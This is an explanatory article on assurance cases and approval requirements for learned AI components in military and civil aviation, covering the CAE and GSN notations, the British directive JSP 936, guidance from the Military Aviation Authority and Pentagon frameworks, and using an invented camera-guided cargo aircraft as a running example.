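# Assurance cases and acceptance criteria for AI in defence and aerospace

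## Assurance cases and the approvals that rest on them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have had to write safety cases for decades, and developers of military and aviation systems now write them too. The subject has become pressing in defence and aerospace because some aircraft now carry learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual ways of showing that airborne software is fit to fly assume that a programmer wrote its behaviour explicitly.

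In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra set the standard that a system must be "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". An assurance case therefore no longer covers a system that is moved to another environment, even if its hardware is unchanged.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls the argument in an assurance case inductive, meaning that its premises give strong reason to believe the conclusion but do not prove it. Testers cannot run every path through software of even moderate size, and analysts cannot list every circumstance an aircraft will meet. Someone therefore has to examine the reasons set out in the case and judge whether they are good enough.

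### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is factual material such as test reports, analyses and design records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. In a real case, the top claim rests on subclaims, those on further subclaims, and the lowest ones on evidence.

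An invented uncrewed cargo aircraft that lands using a camera will serve as the example throughout, and any figures given for it are illustrative. During the approach, a learned component estimates the runway's position relative to the aircraft from each image taken by a forward-facing camera. Conventional flight-control software then steers on that estimate. The hazard is landing off the runway because of a misleading estimate, meaning one that is wrong but plausible enough for the flight controls to follow. A missing estimate is usually less dangerous, since the aircraft can break off the approach and climb away. If the estimate is misleading, no pilot is on board to look out of the window and notice.

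The developer makes the case for a stated set of conditions, the operational design domain (ODD). One small piece of that case takes four lines:

- Claim: within the ODD, the component estimates the runway's position accurately enough for landing.
- Argument: accuracy measured on flights outside the training data will hold in service, provided those flights cover the ODD.
- Evidence: the report of accuracy tests on those flights.
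- Evidence: an audit of the test images against the list of conditions in the ODD.

Without the second line, a reader has a claim and two reports, but no stated reason to expect that good results on last summer's images will hold for next winter's landings.

### The same argument in CAE and GSN

Early cases were long prose documents. Rushby quotes three British safety researchers who complained in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases just to find the argument in them. That frustration led to two graphical notations. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and the University of York originated the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. Both draw a good deal on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished the facts behind a conclusion from the general rule that justifies drawing the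 conclusion from those facts.

In CAE, the four lines become:

- Claim 1: Within the ODD, the component estimates the runway's position accurately enough for landing.
  - Argument 1: Argue from accuracy measured on flights outside the training data.
    - Evidence 1: Accuracy test report.
    - Side claim 1: The test flights cover the ODD.
      - Evidence 2: Coverage audit.

The side claim is the part a newcomer is most likely to leave out. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, use side claims to justify the step from support to conclusion. They also restrict each step to one of five standard "blocks": splitting a claim into parts, substituting an equivalent object, making a vague claim precise, calculating or proving a value, and bringing in evidence directly.

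In GSN a claim is a "goal", the reasoning is a "strategy" and a reference to evidence is a "solution":

- Goal G1: Within the ODD, the component estimates the runway's position accurately enough for landing.
  - Context C1: ODD definition document.
  - Strategy S1: Argument from accuracy measured on flights outside the training data.
    - Assumption A1: The recorded true runway position is correct for every test image.
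    - Goal G2: The component meets its accuracy requirement on the test flights.
      - Solution Sn1: Accuracy test report.
    - Goal G3: The test flights cover the ODD.
      - Solution Sn2: Coverage audit.

The GSN version is longer because the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), allows a strategy to lead only to goals. The writer therefore has to add G2 and G3 and state what each report establishes. A goal has to be a full sentence, but a solution is a noun phrase because it only points to evidence. GSN also has separate symbols for context and for assumptions, which are statements the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. A1 was hidden in the CAE version. If it were written out there, it would appear as a claim with nothing beneath it.

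In GSN diagrams, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles, with arrows running from a claim down to its support. In CAE, the arrows run from the support to the claim. Rushby finds a larger difference in emphasis, in that CAE users tend to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN users rely on the diagram to convey the main argument. He also criticises both notations for leaving parts of their meaning undefined, so that two readers may interpret the same assumption differently.

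A clear diagram can still present a bad argument. SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that what its users write in it is true. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, sets terms and a top-level structure but, according to iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), places no requirements on the quality of the content. A developer can therefore conform to the standard with an unconvincing case.

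### Where safety cases came from

British industry adopted safety cases largely in response to accidents, mostly outside aviation. The nuclear industry was writing them for plant designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, reviewing all health and safety law, set out the principle behind most later regimes, that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it and regulators should set goals instead of prescribing solutions. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes what followed. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974. A disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write safety reports.

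The offshore oil industry stayed outside this system until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*), and regulations followed in 1992. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within about a decade. Safety cases alone are unlikely to explain the fall, since the reform also brought in a new regulator for the industry. Wilkinson thought that even the old prescriptive factory rules owed much of their success to active enforcement.

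The requirement for an explicit argument had a separate origin. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. They had no good way to fit computers into a narrative safety case, so they required an argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. The later, broader term "assurance case" covers security and other properties as well as safety.

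### Argument and compliance

In civil aviation, by contrast, a developer who wants approval for airborne software normally follows DO-178C, a set of guidelines from the American standards body RTCA that lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Two of these are that software requirements trace to system requirements and that testers can verify them. The developer produces evidence for each objective and the authority checks it. Nobody has to write down why meeting all 71 objectives makes the software good enough. Rushby supposes that the drafting committee had an argument for this in mind, but DO-178C does not contain it.

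When regulators ask for an argument, the developer chooses the evidence and has to defend the choice. This suits new technology, which may not have a list of objectives yet, and it makes the developer think about the particular system. Complying with a list also has advantages. Many experts have scrutinised the list, different assessors can apply it in much the same way, and the record is strong. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. A one-off argument may have only a handful of readers outside the team that wrote it, and Rushby worries that they will tend to look for confirmation.

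In practice the two approaches mix. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer supplies a rationale, and it names an assurance case as one way to present that rationale. Bishop and colleagues likewise say that one safety case can combine compliance with standards, argument from claims and investigation of known vulnerabilities. Regimes built on argument also develop their own rules. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator accepts an offshore safety case, it is an offence to operate the facility in a way that departs from it.

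### Hazard, severity, risk and the operational design domain

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, and its severity is how bad that harm could be. In American rules for large civil aircraft, the worst grade, "catastrophic", covers failures that could prevent continued safe flight and landing. For the cargo aircraft, severity depends partly on what lies beside the runway. If it runs off onto empty grass, it may lose its undercarriage, but people may die if it hits a parked fuel truck.

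Risk combines severity with likelihood, and authorities often express the tolerable amount as a numerical target. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, adds exposure as a third factor. One aircraft that lands once a week and a hundred that each land every day may carry the same risk per landing, but the hundred will have far more accidents.

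Severity also drives the development assurance level (DAL), civil aviation's grade of development rigour, which runs from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). Under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, a developer had to meet 66 objectives for level A software, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. The level therefore records how much rigour was required, not a measured failure rate, and an assurance case needs further argument to get from one to the other.

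The ODD sets the boundary for the assurance case. For the cargo aircraft, it might name the permitted runways, the times of day, the lowest visibility and the range of approach angles. Dstl illustrates operation outside the ODD with a vehicle designed for American interstates being driven on British country roads. Dstl wants the case to cover ways of detecting that the system has left its intended environment, and safe responses when it has. British defence policy also uses the ODD. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary of the ministry's AI directive by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists reliable performance within the ODD among the requirements, along with bringing AI-specific risks into the wider safety case.

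### Who writes the case and who accepts the risk

An approval involves four parties. The developer builds the system and, for an aircraft, normally writes the assurance case. The independent assessor, a reviewer outside the development team, looks for specific reasons to doubt the case (called defeaters) and advises the approving authority. The approving authority, a named person or body, accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place) and permits use. The operator flies the aircraft inside the ODD, maintains it and reports what goes wrong.

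The division of responsibility varies between industries. In the offshore industry, the operator writes the safety case, on the reasoning that nobody else knows the installation as well. Wilkinson argues that this works only if the regulator is competent, independent and legally able to stop the activity. He also reports that inspectors found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations with safety cases that made them look better than they were. An assessor who reads only the document could misjudge either kind of installation.

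### What a learned component takes away

In conventional software development, systems engineers state what the software must do. Software engineers turn that into more detailed requirements, then a design, then code, and testers check the result against the requirements. A reviewer can follow this chain in either direction. Rushby reconstructs the argument for the first link, that the detailed requirements correctly state everything the system requirements call for and nothing else. With similar arguments for each later link, a reviewer can pick any line of code and find the reason for it.

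If programmers had written the runway finder by hand, its design would include a rule such as "find two long straight edges that converge towards the horizon", and a reviewer could ask what happens when snow covers one edge. The learned version has no such rule. The developer supplies images labelled with the correct runway position, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its errors on those images are small. The top-level requirement can still be exact, such as a maximum error in metres, but nobody has written down what a runway looks like at the levels below it.

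Dstl says a significant share of the requirements for such algorithms is "imprecisely captured in the training data". Other requirements influence the choice of network or loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. For example, a loss function that treats many small errors as equal to one large error suits the cargo aircraft badly, because only the large error takes it onto the grass.

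A learned component weakens a conventional assurance case in several ways. Reviewers can no longer inspect the design against the requirement, because the weights are not readable in that way. They also cannot inspect the code for behaviour that nobody asked for. If the same hangar stands beside the runway in most of the training images, the network may be locating the hangar instead of the runway, and no line of code will show it. Test results also support narrower conclusions. In ordinary code, a tester can see which inputs follow the same path and choose tests accordingly, but according to Dstl, good results from a learned component give confidence only for the data tested. When a test fails, there is no faulty line to correct, so the developer has to change the data or the training and test again.

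Two of the difficulties Dstl lists, vague requirements and the lack of an easy way to say what the correct output should be, matter less for this aircraft. Surveyors can measure a runway's fixed position, so every test landing has a right answer. A component meant to recognise suspicious behaviour would have both problems in full.

Developers can still assure the software that runs the network and the flight controls that use its output in the ordinary way, because both are ordinary code. They can also check that the network installed on the aircraft matches the one they trained, which matters because onboard hardware may represent numbers less precisely than the training computers did. The gap in the chain is between the requirement and the trained weights. To fill it, the developer needs evidence about the data and from independent tests, and often a conventional monitor that can override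 the learned component. Dstl says such a monitor may reduce the confidence needed in the component itself. When Dstl wrote in 2021, there was no recognised good practice for such components, and developers had to argue each case individually.

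## What military authorities require

Developers of military systems still have to argue much of each assurance case individually, as Dstl found in 2021. British defence now has a policy that lists the evidence an AI project must provide and specifies who approves it, but the policy sets no numerical performance targets. In the United States, Pentagon officials have proposed a framework for AI assurance cases, but the best-known binding rules on autonomy concern weapons. Suppose the British armed forces want to buy the cargo aircraft to supply remote bases.

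### Who has to follow JSP 936

The main British document is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for the ministry's own military and civilian staff. Part 1, dated November 2024, is a directive in which "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice that staff apply as far as they can. The distinction matters when checking a case against JSP 936, because many of the more demanding technical clauses use only "should".

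JSP 936 applies from first concept to disposal, and to everyone from researchers and requirements managers to trials units and end users. It applies to suppliers through their contracts. It covers object recognition in surveillance systems, learning algorithms in command and control, decision aids, and language models used in personnel work. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones and ordinary office tools where little depends on the output. The runway finder is clearly in scope.

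The ministry does not publish a list of compliant systems because it reasons that compliance depends on how a team builds and uses a system, not on what the system does. Two runway finders with the same function could therefore differ in whether they comply.

The ministry's cover note describes much of JSP 936 as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It instructs teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. A team that tailors the requirements must assess and manage the extra risk. An assessor should therefore expect to see assurance cases with gaps, and can ask for the risk assessment behind each gap.

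### What a project owes at each stage

A team that wants to use a learned runway finder first has to explain why it needs one. Under JSP 936, if a component carries major or higher risk, the team should record its reasons for preferring AI to existing technology and get the right level of management to agree to them. For the cargo aircraft, the obvious alternative is satellite positioning, and the team might answer that an enemy can jam it.

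The team must also take legal advice at the start and assess ethical risks against the ministry's five AI principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Reliability matters most for this aircraft, but the others still apply. Under human-centricity, for example, the team has to identify everyone the system affects, including the ground crew near the runway.

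If the runway finder was first developed for a civil product, the team must identify the "military delta", the differences between the military and civil ODDs, and test for any loss of performance. A network trained at well-lit airports with fresh paint may do badly at a dirt strip. An adversary may also try to deceive the camera, which does not normally happen at civil airports.

#### Requirements

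The ministry acknowledges that machine learning often breaks traceability from requirements to code at the low-level requirements, which state how the software will do its job. The team must instead demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

The high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. The cargo aircraft's requirements would therefore state both the permitted error in finding the runway and how the recorded approaches are divided among airfields, times of day and levels of visibility.

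The team must also carry out a hazard analysis that includes failures in the data. The analysis might find, for example, that a wet taxiway beside the runway can look like the runway when the sun is low. The team must report that hazard to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft, who turn it into a new requirement. They might require the flight controls to compare each estimate with the aircraft's position from its other sensors, and to abandon the approach if the two disagree.

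#### Data and training

JSP 936 calls for three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on training data and use test data to decide when they have trained it enough, and a separate team checks the result with verification data. Machine-learning engineers often call the second set "validation data" and the third "test data", so a reviewer should find out which set a supplier's "test results" come from. If developers chose their network by its score on a set of images, that score is not independent evidence.

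The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balanced data need not match the proportions found in service. If snow is rare at the bases the aircraft serves, for example, the network may need more than the natural share of snowy images to learn from them. Accuracy applies to the sensor as well as the labels, because pictures taken with a different camera and lens may not represent what the aircraft will see.

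Where possible, the team should collect verification data separately from training data, and the data should include cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the ODD. If the developers split one summer's flights at random into three sets, all three will share that summer's weather. The team must record where the data came from and keep it under configuration control as strict as that for the model. Synthetic images need their own validation, because a network may rely on features that a human comparing real and synthetic pictures would not notice.

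Every model intended for real use must come with a record of its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. The team must also justify any software library it used and check the library's output, which is a large task for a modern neural network built mostly from open-source parts.

#### Verification and service

Verification must cover the whole ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The team must also demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the ODD. For the cargo aircraft, this means showing what happens in fog thicker than the design allows, even though the operator does not intend to fly in it. If the team tested the network on a different computer from the one on board, it must analyse and address the differences.

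Once the aircraft is in service, the operator must monitor the environment and the component's performance. If the developer retrains the network, the tests must cover old behaviour as well as new, because a network that learns a new airfield may get worse at airfields it learned earlier.

The ministry requires clear performance targets, and confidence in them that matches the risk of failure, but these clauses set no figures, so the project has to supply them. Where AI takes over an existing task, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. That phrase seems to allow a runway finder that does worse than a human pilot at dusk and better at noon, so a case that relies on it should state which conditions the comparison covers.

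### How the ministry grades risk and who approves

Each use of AI must have an overall ethical risk rating, which combines impact with likelihood. The rating determines who has to approve it:

- **Critical or severe:** the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception.
- **Major:** a body that oversees defence as a whole, such as the committees that review requirements and investments.
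- **Moderate or minor:** the Top Level Budget organisation, one of the main divisions of the ministry, which may delegate the decision.

A project can be referred to ministers if its ethical risk is high enough, even if its cost falls below the ordinary financial thresholds. The ministry gives special attention to projects that use AI in "kinetic effects" (broadly, physical attack) and to those that are novel and contentious. Any project, including these, must go to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit when its rating calls for ownership at the top of the department. The cargo aircraft carries no weapon, but a pilotless landing system might count as novel.

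The rating is based on residual risk, which JSP 936 defines as the risk left when the controls are in place and working as intended. Without a runtime monitor, a misleading estimate could cause the cargo aircraft to hit a parked fuel truck, and the team might rate the risk severe. If the team assumes a working monitor, it might rate the risk moderate, which would move the decision from the top of the ministry to a single division. The team's assumption can therefore determine who makes the decision, possibly before anyone has tested the monitor. An assessor should check the evidence for the controls before accepting the rating.

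Each Top Level Budget organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to ensure that ethical assurance is in place across its AI projects. The person in charge of a project, the Senior Responsible Owner, must tell the RAISO about any project of "medium or high" risk. The five risk ratings include neither term, so a cautious project would report anything rated moderate or above. When a system moves from development into service, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. If the network came from abroad, the RAISO must also be satisfied that it meets British policy. Each organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance every year, supported by auditable evidence.

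The detailed method for reaching a rating is in Part 2, not Part 1. In 2025, *Supporting Resources*, a website for research teams working with Dstl, listed Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit closed to the general public. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, recommends starting with a "Five Question Primer" in its first appendix and describes a library of earlier projects and the safeguards considered appropriate for them. A supplier without a contact in the ministry can therefore read the grades but not the procedure for assigning them.

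### Where the safety case comes in

Approval of the ethical risk does not establish that the aircraft is safe to fly. The ministry already had safety standards for that. Defence Standard 00-056, often written 00-56, sets safety management requirements for whole systems and calls for a safety case. Its companion, 00-055, covers the safety of "programmable elements", which include software.

JSP 936 does not ask for a second, freestanding safety case for the AI. The team must analyse the safety risks peculiar to AI and include them in the wider case, showing compliance with the two standards where appropriate. For the cargo aircraft, the evidence gathered under JSP 936 might support claims such as these:

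- Claim: within the ODD, the component meets its accuracy requirement.
  - Evidence: results on verification data that a separate team controlled.
- Claim: the verification data cover the ODD.
  - Evidence: an audit of coverage, including boundary conditions.
- Claim: the aircraft responds safely when conditions leave the ODD.
  - Evidence: demonstrations in fog, in glare and with a dirty lens.
- Claim: the aircraft carries the model that the team verified.
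  - Evidence: configuration records and an analysis of the onboard computer.

JSP 936 states that 00-055 covers machine learning but no other kind of AI, so a team using another technique might have to work out additional safety measures. The ministry wants projects to use civil standards where they can and military ones for specifically military aspects.

JSP 936 uses the term "assurance risk" for the chance that the assurance process itself falls short, perhaps because requirements are imprecise or behaviour is hard to predict. If this risk is too high for an application, the project must not use AI. Otherwise, the effort spent on assurance must match the harm a wrong output could do. The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable. For the cargo aircraft, one slightly wrong image may not matter if the next twenty correct it,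 but a run of images that are all wrong in the same direction matters a great deal. An average error would not distinguish the two cases.

### What the air regulator expects

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates military flying and the design of military aircraft. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (RN/2025/04, 2025) covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so it applies to the runway finder.

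Like JSP 936, the MAA identifies low-level requirements and their verification as the main difficulty. It warns that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in the safety case, and says it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive on resolving these issues without architectural mitigation". In practice, this appears to mean that the regulator has no standard way of accepting a learned component on its own merits, and looks to the design of the surrounding system to limit the damage from a wrong output.

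One such design uses a safety monitor, built by conventional methods, to keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds. The Military Aviation Authority also recommends that early projects train the model on large, high-quality labelled datasets, then freeze it before using it in a defined operational design domain (ODD). The authority believes a component that kept learning in flight would pose significant certification challenges.

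The notice is guidance, so a developer without a monitor would not automatically break a rule. But the MAA asks for designs that reduce the importance of the AI component "as far as practicable", so the developer would have to persuade the regulator some other way. The safety case should also reflect the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of the risk. A single failure rate for the cargo aircraft, with no account of how far it might be wrong, would not do this.

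The route to approval depends on how the MAA categorises the aircraft. If it needs full certification, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a formal way of agreeing with the MAA how to deal with an unusual technical question. For uncrewed aircraft outside full certification, the level of scrutiny depends on the technical characteristics, the intended use and the risk to the lives of second and third parties (broadly, defence personnel exposed to the flight and the general public). The MAA recommends that applicants for these aircraft talk to it early. It also mentions safety nets, manual overrides and "kill" switches as ways to make up for weak assurance of systems that adapt in use. A kill switch needs care on the cargo aircraft, since cutting the engine just before touchdown might cause an accident.

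Military air traffic equipment has a similar procedure, in which the applicant raises an Air Traffic Management Assurance Review Item.

When a project cannot show compliance because no suitable AI standard exists, the MAA still wants the safety case to explain how the design meets the underlying regulatory principles. Trials, tests and analysis supply the evidence, and the operator keeps looking for counter-evidence once the system is in service. The notice rules out relying on tests alone, which the MAA considers no substitute for sound development. The project should acknowledge that the component may behave abnormally and include safeguards against this.

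### What suppliers have to hand over

The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical centre for AI, has published the *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (AIPH), a guide to putting JSP 936 into practice. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates. A model card is a short, living document that records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card does the same for the system around the model and is meant to be the "single source of truth" about risks at that level. The handbook also calls for data cards.

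The system card matters most for the cargo aircraft. A model card could accurately report that the network performs well on clear images and poorly when water covers the lens. Only a system card, which describes the whole aircraft, would show whether anything detects the water, or whether the flight controls can make the aircraft climb away in time.

Whittaker says the handbook contains a process map of activities, evidence and the routes for escalating problems across the development team, the Senior Responsible Owner, the RAISO and the ministry's component organisations. If the cargo aircraft's developers found a weakness they could not fix, they would tell the Senior Responsible Owner and the RAISO. A supplier does not have to appoint its own RAISO, but it will probably need someone to deal with the ministry's. The handbook treats assurance as a cycle, so the cards have to change as the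 system does. The handbook's legal and ethical chapters were unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

JSP 936 also imposes duties on suppliers through their contracts. The ministry's teams must require a supplier to show that it has competent people and adequate processes. If the supplier builds on commercial or open-source software, it must give compelling arguments that doing so has not undermined confidence in the result. The contract should also settle who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests, and who can access them. A ministry that bought only the trained weights of the runway finder could be unable to retrain the network or investigate an accident without the original supplier.

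Contracts may not yet reflect these requirements. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and fresh assurance after a modification, but these duties have yet to become concrete contract terms, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS. A useful contract for the cargo aircraft would state who reviews the landing records, how often, and who pays to renew the evidence after the network changes.

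### Why JSP 936 is hard to put into practice

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined these problems in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), an interpretive review of JSP 936's requirements that found eight areas of difficulty. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary with extracts from the abstract, lists four of them: the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. According to the summary, they concluded that JSP 936 is a foundation for governance, but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it. An interpretive review can show where the requirements leave a project without an answer, but not how often projects fail as a result.

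The first difficulty is that JSP 936 repeatedly calls for confidence "commensurate with" the risk, a phrase that doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. One team might decide that a thousand successful landings are enough for the cargo aircraft, while another, citing the same clause, decides that they are far too few. The teams would have to agree on an acceptance criterion before they could use the clause to settle the disagreement.

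The ministry also says it has no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. Leaders must make sure that staff are competent, and bring in outside help when they are not, but they have no common standard for judging the competence of staff or outside help.

The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which ministers set up in June 2026 to speed up delivery. The taskforce has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls", which could cover some of the approvals in JSP 936 or none of them. A supplier working with it should get written confirmation of which approvals still apply.

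### The Pentagon's claims-based framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to the assurance cases of the previous section. Five of the seven authors work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and the other two work at the research organisations MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The Pentagon cleared the paper for publication in March 2025, but that did not make the framework policy, and the paper does not oblige any programme to follow it.

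The top-level claim of every case under the framework is that, throughout its life and within its defined scope, the system will do what it is intended to do "without introducing unacceptable risks". This claim covers performance as well as safety. For example, it would fail for a cargo aircraft that never hit anything but abandoned every landing approach, because the aircraft would deliver no cargo.

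The paper calls for a single argument that combines evidence separate offices now collect. In its example, a security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board checks its mechanical reliability, but neither notices that someone could alter an image slightly and make the robot move dangerously. The cargo aircraft is vulnerable in the same way. A pattern painted beside the runway might mislead its camera without anyone tampering with a computer, and each office could reasonably assume that the other was dealing with the risk.

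#### Three phases

In the first phase, the developer prepares for assurance by describing the mission, the system, its AI components and its foreseeable misuse. The developer then breaks the top-level claim into subclaims and identifies the evidence needed and the methods for reviewing and accepting the case. The developer records all this in an assurance plan, along with the assigned roles, schedules and resources and how assurance will continue after the system enters service.

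The second phase establishes assurance. The developer plans and conducts an assessment, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked, usually several times. Reviewers then examine the case using the method in the plan, and the designated people accept it or send it back. The system leaves this phase only when they accept the top-level case.

In the third phase, the operator maintains assurance by monitoring the system, controlling changes, investigating incidents and reassessing at regular intervals or after major changes. Any of these can send the system back to an earlier phase. For instance, the plan might require a new accuracy assessment before the next delivery if the cargo aircraft is fitted with a new camera.

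#### Criteria and gates

Kapusta and colleagues promise "tangible completion criteria, and explicit approval gates". The clearest gate is acceptance of the top-level case, and the required documents mark the end of each phase. However, the framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, or specify who should carry out reviews and approvals. The developer has to establish these criteria and procedures, with guidance from its own organisation.

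An approved assurance plan first appears among the outputs of the second phase, after the assessments, so a developer could ask the authority to approve an accuracy limit for the cargo aircraft when everyone already knows the result. The authority can prevent this by agreeing the criteria before verification starts and recording any later change.

According to the paper itself, the process needs more detail before programmes can use it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), an analysis of the Pentagon's pathway for buying software, also finds a gap in practical guidance. Controls for AI often exist in principle, but the documents that guide programmes do not include them consistently. Unless officials already know what to ask for, a programme is likely to depend on local expertise or the contractor's own approach. An official without experience of machine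 learning might accept a high accuracy figure for the runway finder without asking which airfields it was based on.

### Autonomous weapons and legal review

The Pentagon's binding internal rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An unarmed cargo aircraft does not meet this definition, even if it can land without human help.

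The January 2023 edition requires senior officials to review a covered weapon twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it before fielding, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Lawyers also review the weapon at both points. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and certain supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A programme should confirm which edition is in force before it plans around these reviews.

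The reviews overlap in content with an assurance case. Officials ask whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, whether realistic tests show that the weapon works as intended, and how the design limits the consequences of failure. They could answer much of this with evidence from a well-made case, but accepting the case would not replace the required approvals.

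Legal review has a separate basis in international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, while the United States is not but reviews weapons under its own policy. A weapon could meet every reliability target and still fail such a review, for instance if its effects were indiscriminate by nature.

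British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets (quoted in Computer Weekly, *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, 2026). For each agreed context of use, JSP 936 requires a statement of where that involvement occurs and who is accountable. The team must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and AI, partly to supply evidence for safety cases and legal reviews. The same analysis can therefore help safety reviewers judge whether the operator has time to prevent an accident and help legal reviewers judge whether the operator can comply with the law of armed conflict.

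### The documents compared

| Document | Required or recommended artefact | Approver | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1 | Ethical risk assessment, hazard analysis, data records, verification evidence | Depends on the risk rating, from a Top Level Budget organisation up to ministers | Compulsory policy for ministry staff; reaches suppliers through contracts |
| Defence Standards 00-056 and 00-055 | Safety case and supporting evidence on programmable elements | The official who owns the safety risk | Binding on a supplier when the contract requires them |
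| RN/2025/04 | Safety case covering AI risks; review item for certified aircraft and air traffic equipment | MAA agrees the approach to assurance | Guidance; the MAA's underlying regulations still apply |
| *AI Practitioner's Handbook* | Model, data and system cards | None of its own; escalation through the project owner and RAISO | Guidance |
| CDAO authors' framework | Assurance plan and assurance cases | People named in the plan | None; a published proposal |
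| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Evidence for senior and legal reviews of covered weapons | Three senior officials before development, and three before fielding | Binding within the Pentagon; not a statute |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Determination of whether a new weapon is lawful | Each state decides | Treaty obligation on states that are party to it |

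## What civil aviation regulators require

To sell the cargo aircraft to civil operators as well, the manufacturer would need approval from a civil authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both usually judge airborne software against a recognised list of objectives, but neither has a finished list for learned components. EASA has proposed one, an international committee is drafting another, and the FAA works out what evidence it needs project by project.

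### From a hazard to a list of objectives

Civil approval starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, ask what would happen if each function failed, and grade the consequences by severity. They assess the loss of a function separately from a wrong output that nobody notices, and the worse outcome sets the development assurance level (DAL). For the runway finder, the worse outcome is a misleading estimate, which could kill the crew of the parked fuel truck, so the finder would be at level A or B.

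*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards that apply at each step. Engineers follow ARP4761A for the safety assessment, which produces failure-rate targets, and ARP4754A for developing the system. They then assign a level to each software and hardware item. Software developers follow DO-178C and hardware developers follow DO-254, with more objectives to meet at higher levels.

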